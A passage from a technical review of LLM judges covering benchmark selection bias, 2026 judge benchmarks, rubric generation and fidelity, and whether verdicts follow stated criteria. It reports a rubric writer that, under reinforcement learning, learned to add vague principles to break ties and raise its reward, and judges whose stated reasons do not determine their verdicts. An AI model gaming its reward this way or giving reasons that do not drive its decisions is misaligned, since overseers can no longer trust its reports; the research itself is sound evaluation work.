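Compared this way, the two kinds of judge are about equally accurate. The pointwise judge's 15-point advantage on PPE Correctness at 8B disappears, and its remaining lead on JudgeBench is only slightly larger than the sampling error.

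The pointwise judge fails to reach a decision less often than the pairwise judge. On PPE Correctness, the 8B pairwise judge reversed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs, while the pointwise judge gave tied scores on 9.4%. At 70B, the figures are 21.9% and 13.7%. A developer can also see a tie immediately, but has to run the pairwise judge a second time to detect a reversal.

### Selection and unequal rivals

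Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose among their saved models, which favours J1 on that benchmark because the highest score is usually partly due to chance. Suppose ten saved models are equally good, and chance moves each model's score by a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be almost half a point above the models' true level, which is about the size of EvalPlanner's lead over LMUnit.

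Saha and colleagues avoided this problem by using 300 separate examples to choose among saved copies of the model. But they used RewardBench to test design choices such as the type of plan, the number of traces and the number of DPO rounds, and the finished method uses the option that scored best in each test. If they settled the design after seeing those results, it is partly tuned to RewardBench.

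Other developers have had years to do the same. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlated less strongly for other developers' reward models than for models they had trained themselves. They suspect that some developers had fitted their models to the original benchmark. Frick and colleagues had already found that, among top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used as rewards in training.

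The competing judges also had different starting points. EvalPlanner beat DeepSeek-GRM-27B by 5.7 points on PPE overall (67.9 against 62.2), but its seed model, which is more than twice the size of DeepSeek-GRM, led by 3.6 points before EvalPlanner's training. Saha and colleagues also limited their comparison to judges that explain their verdicts. A 27B scalar reward model from DeepSeek, which writes no reasoning, scored 67.5 on PPE, almost the same as the 70B EvalPlanner.

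The headline result on FollowBenchEval has a similar weakness. Saha and colleagues report a 13-point lead over Skywork-Critic, but they compare the version of EvalPlanner built on Llama 3.3 with a rival built on Llama 3.1. Llama 3.3 already matched Skywork-Critic at 52.2 without EvalPlanner's training. When both judges are built on Llama 3.1, EvalPlanner leads by 4.4 points, or nine pairs, which could be chance. Saha and colleagues also built the benchmark. Its labels depend on whether an answer meets stated constraints, which leaves little room for bias in favour of one judge, but other teams had no opportunity to prepare for it.

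### Judge benchmarks in late 2026

General-purpose models with no training as judges have since scored higher than EvalPlanner. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. Six beat EvalPlanner's 93.9% on RewardBench, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.6%. The comparison is approximate, because Llama-3.3-70B scored 3.8 points higher in their set-up than in Saha and colleagues'.

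The change on JudgeBench is much larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, the model that wrote the answers. These figures come from one verdict per pair, so they can't be set directly beside EvalPlanner's position-consistent 56.6. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

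Here p_o is the observed agreement with the labels and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini's kappa of 0.841 corresponds to about 92% agreement if chance agreement is 50%. This is below its stated accuracy, perhaps because it sometimes declared a tie. Even at 92%, a judge that is equally accurate in both orders must get at least 84% of pairs right in both, far more than EvalPlanner or J1 does.

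JudgeBench is no longer difficult for the strongest models, though it still separates weaker ones. Across the 21 models, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench. Position bias was generally greater on JudgeBench's hard pairs than on MT-Bench. Among the 16 models tested for it, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses was 17% on JudgeBench and 9% on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, however, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

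RewardBench 2, where judges mostly pick the best of four answers, leaves more room for improvement than the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. The best score in their 2025 results was 84.1, and no leading model exceeded 66.3 on precise instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which holds results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

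Newer benchmarks test longer and more varied work. *RankJudge* (2026) rates general models on an Elo scale by how well they judge conversations with several turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 1959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1867. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 1510, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a model that writes excellent answers isn't necessarily an excellent judge. Gemma 4 31B, a model with downloadable weights, scores 1695 at less than a tenth of Gemini's price.

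Other benchmarks test judges on records of an AI agent's actions instead of answers. In *OSReward* (2026), 27 models that can read images judge whether an agent completed a computer task, based on its last five screens and its written reasoning. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose between two records of agents using tools. Scalar reward models, trained reasoning judges and general models all did much worse on long records. EvalPlanner's training data contain no such records of agents' actions.

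### Specialised judges and general models

Specialised training still makes a large difference for small models. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, alongside two general Qwen models that give their verdicts in text:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
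| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 97.6 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 76.4 |

The specialised model beats a general one four times its size on every benchmark. It also scores higher than the 70B EvalPlanner on RewardBench and RM-Bench, though it is much smaller and writes no reasoning. The set-ups differ, but that alone probably doesn't explain a 10-point gap on RM-Bench. A model evidently doesn't need to write a plan to be highly accurate on these benchmarks.

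Whether reward models beat the largest general models depends on the task. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, the best scalar reward model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 84.1 to 79.5 on RewardBench 2 overall. Gemini was far better at mathematics (89.8 against 77.6) but far worse at rejecting off-topic answers (80.5 against 98.4). The team made the off-topic answers by having a model respond to slightly altered prompts, much as Wang and colleagues did for the Self-Taught Evaluator. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct, the best general models of 2026 lead Skywork-Reward-V2 by almost 20 points.

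Qian and colleagues also found that specialised judges don't consistently beat general ones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had taught to reason, but that had no special training as a judge, beat Skywork-Critic and the Self-Taught Evaluator on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and PPE. It trailed them only on RewardBench, by less than a point. Qian and colleagues' own 14-billion-parameter judge, which writes out a discussion among several imagined evaluators, did better than all three on every benchmark. Its position-consistent accuracy on their larger version of JudgeBench was 68.0%, compared with 54.7% for Skywork-Critic.

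Liu and Wang's results for ReVeR show the same division between tasks. ReVeR slightly outscored its much larger teacher on three sets of instruction-following pairs, including the precise instructions in RewardBench 2 (55.0 against 53.1). On JudgeBench, the teacher scored higher on both knowledge questions (69.2 against 64.4) and reasoning questions (81.9 against 72.9).

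## How good the generated plans are

Saha and colleagues tested EvalPlanner's verdicts but did not grade its plans. Grading plans requires good plans for comparison. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides expert-written rubrics for 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. Seven judges averaged 56% accuracy on these pairs with rubrics they wrote themselves and 83% with the experts' rubrics. Some of that gap probably comes from how the team chose the pairs and how the experts wrote the rubrics.

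### The pairs and the expert rubrics

The pairs come from existing benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. They cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair if it was hard in at least one of three ways:

- The instruction combines several requirements, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon.
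- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has more elaborate formatting or sounds more confident.
- When other judge models reasoned about the pair, their reasoning contained at least two distinct errors.

Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping only criteria that both supported. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria, usually 4 to 6.

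### The rubric gap

Each judge compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the expert rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric | Gap between the rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
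| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

The last two conditions differ only in the rubric. Switching to the expert rubric adds 22 to 28 points, so the judges' errors come mainly from poor rubrics rather than from applying criteria badly. The remaining errors, about 15% for DeepSeek-v3.2, come from misapplied criteria and debatable labels.

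In a smaller test on 100 pairs, people also applied the rubrics. They reached 92% accuracy with expert rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, while Gemini reached 83% and 54% with the same rubrics. Using expert rubrics instead of Gemini's raised accuracy by about 30 points, while having people apply the rubrics instead of Gemini raised it by 7 to 9.

The design doesn't hold rubric length constant. Most of the self-written rubrics came from a prompt adapted from OpenRubrics and have about 15 criteria, roughly three times as many as the experts wrote. A longer list gives a judge more chances to make a mistake, but length can't explain most of the gap, because TICK's checklists average about six criteria and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored only 50.4 with them.

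Whether a judge's own rubric beats having none is much less certain. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing. The five judges that scored highest without a rubric gained between 1.6 and 4.4 points from writing one, and the sampling error of such a difference is about 2 points. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports a separate run in which GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1 without a rubric and 51.8 with its own. The score without a rubric was 16 points higher than in the table. Across five judges in that run, the averages were 57.4 without a rubric and 57.3 with a self-written one.

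Training a plan writer doesn't necessarily help either. In the same tests, Rubric-ARM scored 48.6. GPT-OSS-120B scored 52.0 with Rubric-ARM's rubrics and 55.2 with no rubric.

The gap between generated and expert rubrics is smallest where the instruction states its requirements explicitly. On instruction following, Gemini-3-Flash scored 74.2% with its own rubrics and 85.5% with the experts'. On safety, it scored 25.3% with its own and 91.3% with the experts'. A score that far below 50% means the generated rubrics usually favoured the wrong answer. In one example, the user asks for a lurid description of a celebrity's body, and the generated rubric checks for the requested details, so a refusal fails. Safety makes up only 7% of the pairs and accounts for about a sixth of this judge's overall gap.

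### Sampling and refining more rubrics

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether extra computation would improve the rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0 with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8 with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57. Asking the judges to refine their rubrics over successive rounds did no better. Gemini-3-Flash went from 58.0 to 58.6 and then 58.2, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 46.7 to 45.7.

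Expert criteria behaved differently. With only two of them, chosen at random, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4, and with up to eight it reached 85.3.

A likely reason is that one model's rubrics tend to repeat the same ideas. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study, GER-Eval, which found that generated rubrics are consistent within a model but differ considerably between models. More samples from the same model would then omit the same criteria.

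### Measuring agreement with the experts

Plan fidelity is how closely a generated plan agrees with the criteria that experts wrote for the same instruction. RubricBench measures it with three numbers. Suppose the expert rubric has M criteria and the generated one has K. If H of the expert criteria have at least one match in the generated rubric, and U of the generated criteria match nothing in the expert rubric, then:

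Rubric recall = H / M

Unmatched rate = U / K

Structural F1 = 2 · recall · precision / (recall + precision), where precision = 1 − unmatched rate

Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched rate the "hallucination rate". Structural F1 is high only if the rubric covers most of the expert criteria and adds little else.

In an imaginary example, a user requests a two-hour walking tour for elderly visitors. The four expert criteria are that the tour fits into two hours, lists its stops in order, includes rest breaks and avoids steps. The five generated criteria cover the duration, the order of stops, historical background, a friendly tone and toilets along the route. Two of the four expert criteria have a match, so recall is 50%. Three of the five generated criteria have none, so the unmatched rate is 60%, precision is 40%, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%.

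The table shows the results for five ways of generating rubrics.

| Method | Structural F1 | Unmatched rate | Rubric recall | Average number of criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RocketEval | 38.3 | 54.1% | 35.4% | 4.4 |
| CheckEval | 38.2 | 68.7% | 53.8% | 14.6 |
| OpenRubrics | 31.5 | 72.6% | 47.5% | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 28.3 | 76.2% | 40.4% | 13.2 |
| TICK | 24.8 | 74.1% | 26.3% | 6.3 |

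Even the long rubrics miss about half of what the experts considered essential. CheckEval has the best recall, perhaps because it builds its questions from general criteria that people supply.

These scores depend on what counts as a match. A Qwen model judges whether two criteria match, under the rule that they must accept and reject essentially the same answers. It agreed with human annotators on 79% of 200 generated criteria. That may be only slightly better than always answering "no match", which would agree about 75% of the time if three-quarters of the criteria in the sample had no match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) avoids using a language model for this step and counts two criteria as matching if a numerical measure of their similarity exceeds 0.7, so scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

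Like RubricBench, *RubricRAG* (2026) found low agreement between generated and human-written rubrics. On medical and research questions, the two overlapped little in wording and only moderately in meaning. Showing rubrics for similar questions to the model brought its wording closer to the experts', but a judge's ratings of similarity in meaning didn't improve correspondingly.

### Plans that reverse the verdict

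In one RubricBench example, a user asks for generic Java code to convert SQL database queries into MongoDB queries "to handle all the cases". No short program could do this. The expert rubric requires an answer to say so, state which queries it supports, and provide code for those.

The model's rubric is based on a literal reading of "all the cases". It requires particular tools and programming patterns, such as the JSqlParser library, that the user never mentioned. Answer A is a partial converter that claims to handle everything. Answer B explains why handling everything is impossible and offers code for a limited set of queries. B wins under the expert rubric, but under the generated one A passes the implementation checks and B fails for being incomplete, so following the generated rubric carefully leads to the wrong verdict.

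A second example is the question "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which leaves out the interest rate. One answer is a request for the rate, and the other is a total calculated at an assumed 3%. The experts preferred the request. Liu and Wang ran two systems on this pair. Rubric-ARM's rubric required an answer to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, and its judge chose the calculation. ReVeR's rubric allowed either a request for the missing information or a clearly stated assumption, but also required correct arithmetic. The calculated total was $336,961 instead of the correct $291,272, so ReVeR chose the request. Its rubric was more permissive than the experts' and still led to the right verdict, so low agreement with experts does not always make a plan bad.

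### Reasons to discount the gap

The gap is probably larger on these pairs than it would be on ordinary requests, because the team looked for cases where judge models reason badly or where the worse answer looks more impressive. If models misunderstand what matters in a task, they will tend to make the same mistake when writing a rubric for it, whereas a human expert has no particular reason to. The figures measure how judges do on hard pairs, which are important, but not how often such pairs occur.

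"Hallucination rate" is also a misleading name for the share of unmatched criteria. In the walking-tour example, checking for toilets is sensible even though it isn't in the expert rubric. In another analysis, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate how necessary each criterion was, from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating, reserved for irrelevant or invented criteria, to 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of the experts' own. Since 54% to 76% of generated criteria were unmatched, most of the unmatched ones were probably relevant to some degree.

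Recall is the more worrying measure, because a missing essential criterion can reverse a verdict. But it is only meaningful if the expert list is right, and the expert rubrics may partly reflect what the labels reward. Annotators didn't see the two answers, but the final check tested the rubrics on other model answers to make sure they could separate good from bad. Liu and Wang print an expert rubric for a request to recommend a college while using the letter "p" at least 15 times. One criterion requires a continuous paragraph without bullet points. The instruction doesn't mention bullet points, but the answer labelled better has none and the other has a bulleted list.

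One example can't show how common this is. The test with human judges doesn't show it either, because nobody judged the pairs without a rubric. People scored 92% with expert rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. If they would have scored 90% unaided, the expert rubrics helped little, and Gemini's led people to misjudge many pairs they would otherwise have judged correctly. If they would have scored 65% unaided, most of the information about which answer the label favours came from the expert rubrics. A better test would have new experts write rubrics for instructions before anyone generates or labels the answers.

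### When higher accuracy lowers fidelity

Liu and Wang found that reinforcement learning on ReVeR's rubric writer raised average accuracy by a point but reduced agreement with RubricBench's expert rubrics. This suggests that writing better plans is not the easiest way to earn a reward for correct verdicts.

| Rubric writer | Chat, precision | Chat, recall | Chat, F1 | Instruction following, precision | Instruction following, recall | Instruction following, F1 |
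| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric-ARM | 24.2 | 25.3 | 23.6 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR after imitation | 37.5 | 31.1 | 32.1 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 29.3 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 39.0 | 39.2 | 38.1 |

The cause is that a rubric gets a reward of 0 for a tie, the same as for a wrong verdict. Suppose the user wants an answer entirely in Spanish and both answers comply. A rubric containing only that hard rule produces a tie, so its reward is 0. If the rubric writer adds a vague principle such as "explains the topic accurately", the judge grades each answer from 0 to 100, and the scores will almost always differ. Even if the difference is random, the better answer wins half the time, so the average reward rises to 0.5. The rubric writer therefore learns to add principles whether or not they are informative.

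The rubrics changed as this explanation predicts. The share of hard rules fell from 48% to 38% on chat and from 66% to 53% on instruction following, while the number of criteria stayed about the same. Ties fell from 3.5% to 0.9% of chat pairs and from 4.1% to 1.4% of instruction-following pairs. Some specific checks disappeared, such as whether an answer was entirely in Spanish or whether a limerick had the right rhyme scheme. General words became more common. For example, "accurately" appeared in 7.2% of chat criteria, up from 1.9%.

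The gain from fewer ties and the loss from weaker criteria roughly cancelled out. Accuracy on the same RubricBench prompts barely changed, going from 52.7 to 52.3 on chat and from 61.0 to 62.1 on instruction following. After reinforcement learning, principles decided 43% of the instruction-following pairs, up from 35%, but the judge was right on only 46.5% of those, compared with 77.1% of the pairs that hard rules decided.

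Fidelity to the expert criteria seems to matter more for instruction following than for chat. On instruction following, the reinforcement-trained ReVeR judged 37% of pairs correctly when its rubric matched no expert criterion, 64% when it matched two and 72% when it matched three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many it matched. The expert chat rubrics may be a less reliable standard, or the judge may be worse at applying criteria about open-ended quality.

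Liu and Wang don't test a reward that gives partial credit for ties, which would weaken the incentive to add vague principles. If a tie earned 0.5, breaking it at random would not raise the reward on average.

### Recursive refinement

Some methods improve a rubric by testing it on sample answers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* introduces one called recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). For each instruction, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro write four sample answers each, and a model reads them and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, on the grounds that a criterion that most answers meet is little help in picking the best one.

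One filter discards any criterion that favours an answer from Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o, and a second discards near-duplicates. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the process expanded the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The team also reduces the weight of criteria that tend to give the same result. Their analysis shows why this matters. Suppose all m criteria have equal weight, each favours the better answer by an average amount μ, and each has random error with variance σ². If the errors of any two criteria have correlation ρ, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most

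exp( −m · μ² / (2σ² · [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]) )

For m criteria with correlation ρ between them, the effective number of independent criteria is m / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]. Twenty uncorrelated criteria count as 20, but at a correlation of 0.5, 4 criteria count as 1.6 and 20 count as only 1.9. This may also help explain why sampling more rubrics from one model helped so little on RubricBench.

The table gives accuracy with the same model writing the rubrics and judging.

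| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE Preference | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the instruction alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

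Judging with rubrics written from the instruction alone did worse than judging with no rubric, and on JudgeBench it did worse than guessing. Ties may be part of the reason, since an answer wins only if its score is strictly higher. EvalPlanner's judge avoids ties of this kind because it weighs its findings in words instead of comparing scores.

Much of RRD's gain on JudgeBench depends on which model writes the sample answers. RRD scored 62.3 with only GPT-4o's answers and 72.4 with only Gemini's. GPT-4o wrote the answers in the benchmark and often gets these questions wrong, so its samples give the rubric writer little new information. Gemini is a stronger model, and its samples probably show what a correct solution looks like. The prompt forbids criteria that reveal the answer, but a criterion about a necessary step can still reveal part of the solution. RRD is therefore partly a way to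 give one model another's knowledge, which is useful but makes its score weaker evidence of how well a model can plan by itself.

The filter that favors GPT-4o over Llama can also fail on questions of value, where people may prefer caution or brevity. The team acknowledges this and recommends turning the filter off for such questions.

On RubricBench, RRD did slightly worse than simple self-written rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* reimplemented RRD from its paper, because the original code was unavailable, and scored 57.6 with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The same judge scored 59.0 with the self-written rubrics. The reimplementation may not be a faithful copy, because it kept about 10 criteria per instruction, half as many as the original did on JudgeBench. It also took a lot of computation, with about 238 checks of sample answers for each instruction before judging began.

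Refinement without labels can also make judges agree more with each other but not with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), this happened with five judges after Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the rubrics in three existing sets of annotation guidelines. *Rubricon* (2026) selects among draft rubrics, fills gaps and removes misleading criteria. It reports better rubrics but still recommends expert review.

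### Support Vector Rubrics

Support Vector Rubrics (SVR) learns reusable criteria from labelled pairs of answers. A language model reads pairs from HelpSteer3 and proposes criteria that the better answer meets and the worse one doesn't, which produces a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For a new instruction, a small network uses the words in the prompt to choose six criteria from the bank, without seeing the answers.

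The judge compares the answers on each chosen criterion, and a program adds up the results:

F = Σ_i α_i(x) · w_i · z_i

Here α_i(x) is the relevance of criterion i to instruction x, and w_i is the criterion's general importance. The result z_i is positive if answer A does better and negative if B does. Passing a criterion that the other answer fails counts for 1, and doing better on that criterion adds 0.25. A wins if F is positive.

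Suppose the combined weights of two criteria are 0.6 and 0.2. A passes the first and B fails it, so z is 1.25. Both pass the second but B is slightly better, so z is −0.25. F is 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.70, and A wins.

Training adjusts the weights so that the answer labelled better wins by a clear margin. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers that depend mainly on examples near the boundary between two classes. Similarly, the team finds pairs that SVR gets wrong or barely right, has a model write more answers that are plausible but inferior, and derives new criteria from them. It repeats this over three rounds.

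With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, *Support Vector Rubrics* reports 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, well above the 59.0% for self-written rubrics and just below the 83.1% for the experts' rubrics. Four other judges using its rubric bank score between 77.4% and 82.4%.

SVR probably doesn't close the gap by writing expert-like plans. Its accuracy is still 81.5 when it uses only the highest-weighted criterion, but drops to 64.3 when all six criteria are weighted equally. Coding, science and mathematics make up almost half of RubricBench, but criteria specific to those subjects account for only 34 of 45,693 selections. SVR still judges about 83% of the pairs in these subjects correctly, using criteria about general quality, instruction following, chat or even safety.

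The verdicts also differ from those from expert rubrics. Both approaches are right on 69.6% of pairs, and exactly one is right on 26.8%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 68.8%. In one case, a user asked for a personal introduction to be polished, and SVR preferred a tidy list of suggestions over the rewritten text. Under the expert rubric, the answer should return the revised introduction.

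SVR has probably learned general patterns in the kinds of answers people prefer. These patterns may be especially useful on RubricBench, because the team selected many pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more elaborate. Applying a criterion such as "avoid unrequested expansion" would then often identify the right answer without requiring an understanding of the task. Testing a rule that always picks the shorter answer would help show how much of the score length alone explains.

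The training and test data may also overlap somewhat, because RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. The SVR team removed training examples that shared a 13-word sequence with the benchmarks. But prompts such as "how to drink water" are too short to contain one, so they could remain in the training data unless the check also covered the answers.

On ordinary benchmarks, the learned criteria make little difference on average compared with using no rubric. Across the categories of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averages 87.0 without a rubric, 78.5 with its own rubrics and 87.2 with SVR. SVR helps most on RewardBench 2's precise instructions, where it raises accuracy from 67.5 to 81.9. It lowers accuracy on that benchmark's safety questions from 83.3 to 72.4, and only 33 of the bank's criteria concern safety.

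## Whether the verdict follows the plan

Even a good plan doesn't explain a verdict if the judge misapplies it or decides on other grounds. Saha and colleagues present EvalPlanner's plans as making its judgements more transparent, but they measure only its verdicts.

### Three meanings of "transparent"

People may call a judge transparent because they can read its reasoning. Any judge that writes an intelligible argument meets this standard, including EvalPlanner.

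They may also mean that the execution follows the plan, with the judge applying every criterion in it correctly and adding no others.

In the strictest sense, a verdict follows the plan if the judge's stated reasons determine it, so that different findings would lead to a different verdict. A judge could go through every criterion correctly and still pick the answer it would have picked without them.

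A judge can reach the right verdict by ignoring a faulty plan, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether it follows its plan.

### Correct criteria, wrong verdicts

Even with expert rubrics, accuracy on RubricBench levelled off near 85%. People applying the same rubrics made about half as many errors as Gemini, so roughly half of Gemini's errors may be failures to apply the rubric correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways judges misapply a correct rubric.

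In one case, a programmer needs to fix the spacing between randomly placed planets. The expert rubric requires a complete replacement for one function. Answer A provides the whole function, while answer B provides only a patch and a separate alternative. The judge writes that B fails this requirement, then chooses B for its better diagnosis and explanation. It applies the criterion correctly but lets other qualities outweigh it.

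In another case, two answers about drinking water both meet every criterion. The judge still has to pick one, so it chooses B on the grounds that it fits healthy hydration practices slightly better, which is not a criterion in the rubric. The rubric and the forced choice are as much at fault as the judge, because the criteria alone could not decide between the two answers.

Newer models make similar mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes a rubric that requires the text shown to the user to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English text because the user's prompt was in English. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 marked an answer about GitHub's filters for code that matches public code as failing because the answer didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary precaution. The rubric didn't require it to.

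Some criteria are also hard to check by reading. Liu and Wang compared ReVeR and Rubric-ARM on the request for a college recommendation that uses the letter "p" at least 15 times. Both systems wrote essentially the same rule. Answer A contains 16 p's and answer B 13, and the experts preferred A. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a short program and chose A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the answers, and it chose B in all three repeats with the answers in either order.

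Rubric-ARM's explanations are more revealing than its error. When A came first, its judge wrote that only B met the requirement. When B came first, it wrote that both answers failed but B came closer. The verdict stayed the same even though the finding about B changed from pass to fail, which suggests that something other than the count determined the choice.

### Interference between criteria

An EvalPlanner judge works through its whole plan in one pass. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that a verdict on one criterion can change depending on which others the judge assesses in the same pass. The team calls this rubric interference and tests for it in four ways:

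- Judge a criterion alone, then together with the full set.
- Judge it in a small set, then in a larger one.
- Change the order of the criteria.
- Add criteria from unrelated conversations.

The answer stays the same throughout, so a judge that treated each criterion separately would never change its verdict.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, Qwen3-32B gave 88.7% of criteria the same verdict whether it judged them one at a time or all together, but every verdict stayed the same in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower because a longer list of criteria has more chances for a verdict to change. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will do so about 30% of the time. Random variation in the judge's output explains little of these changes, since repeated runs with different random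 seeds agreed at least 98% of the time.

The effect grows with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions whose answers are scored from 0 to 4 on each criterion, the average change in Qwen3-32B's scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Adding irrelevant criteria changed at least one score in 80% of the samples.

In one example, the model scored an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. When it judged each criterion separately, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factual support. When it judged both together with a third criterion, readability, it gave the same answer 4 and 2. When judging factual support alone, the model had called the concept accurate but unsupported by a citation. In the joint assessment, it wrote that the answer provided no evidence at all.

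To address this, the team trains the model towards its own separate judgements. The model writes a joint assessment, and a slowly updated copy of the model processes each part of that text given only the relevant criterion. Training then brings the model's word probabilities closer to the copy's. This self-distillation needs no human labels. The table shows how often all verdicts on a sample were the same in separate and joint judging, and how often joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's.

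| Judge | Same verdicts, HealthBench | Same verdicts, ResearchQA | Agreement with GPT-4.1, HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 72.6% → 75.5% |

The training clearly makes judges more consistent on ResearchQA. The HealthBench results are less certain because the held-out test set has only 50 of the 500 samples. At that size, the sampling error on a figure of 36% is about 7 percentage points, and Qwen3-14B's gain is only two samples.

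The last column shows that a judge can be consistent without being correct. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it judged the criteria together (77.3%) than separately (72.9%). Training it to imitate its separate judgements therefore moved it towards the less accurate set, as measured by agreement with GPT-4.1. Some of what the team calls interference may therefore be useful context.

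### Changing the criteria

A more direct test of whether a verdict depends on the plan is to change a criterion and see whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Another model reversed the meaning of one criterion per conversation, while the answer stayed the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma's answers and 32.2% with Llama's.

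A good judge wouldn't necessarily change its verdict every time a criterion is reversed, because an answer can fail both versions. An answer that never mentions aspirin, for example, fails both "recommends aspirin" and "warns against aspirin". But the judge also did badly when the team kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. For each of 493 criteria, it assessed one answer written to satisfy the criterion and one written to violate it. It correctly judged the first "met" and the second "unmet" in 37.7% of cases, while random guessing would have achieved 25%. The small model that wrote these answers probably made some mistakes, but the team checked its output.

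Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts using the criterion but not the answer, and the classifiers did better than chance. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, a classifier could learn that answers rarely give an exact drug dose, and so predict those verdicts well even if the judge considered every answer.

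Current models respond to criteria much more strongly. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as judges of security reports about imaginary cloud systems. They planted the security problems themselves, so they knew 24 reports were correct and 48 were flawed. The judge answered yes or no to each criterion, and a report passed only if every answer was yes.

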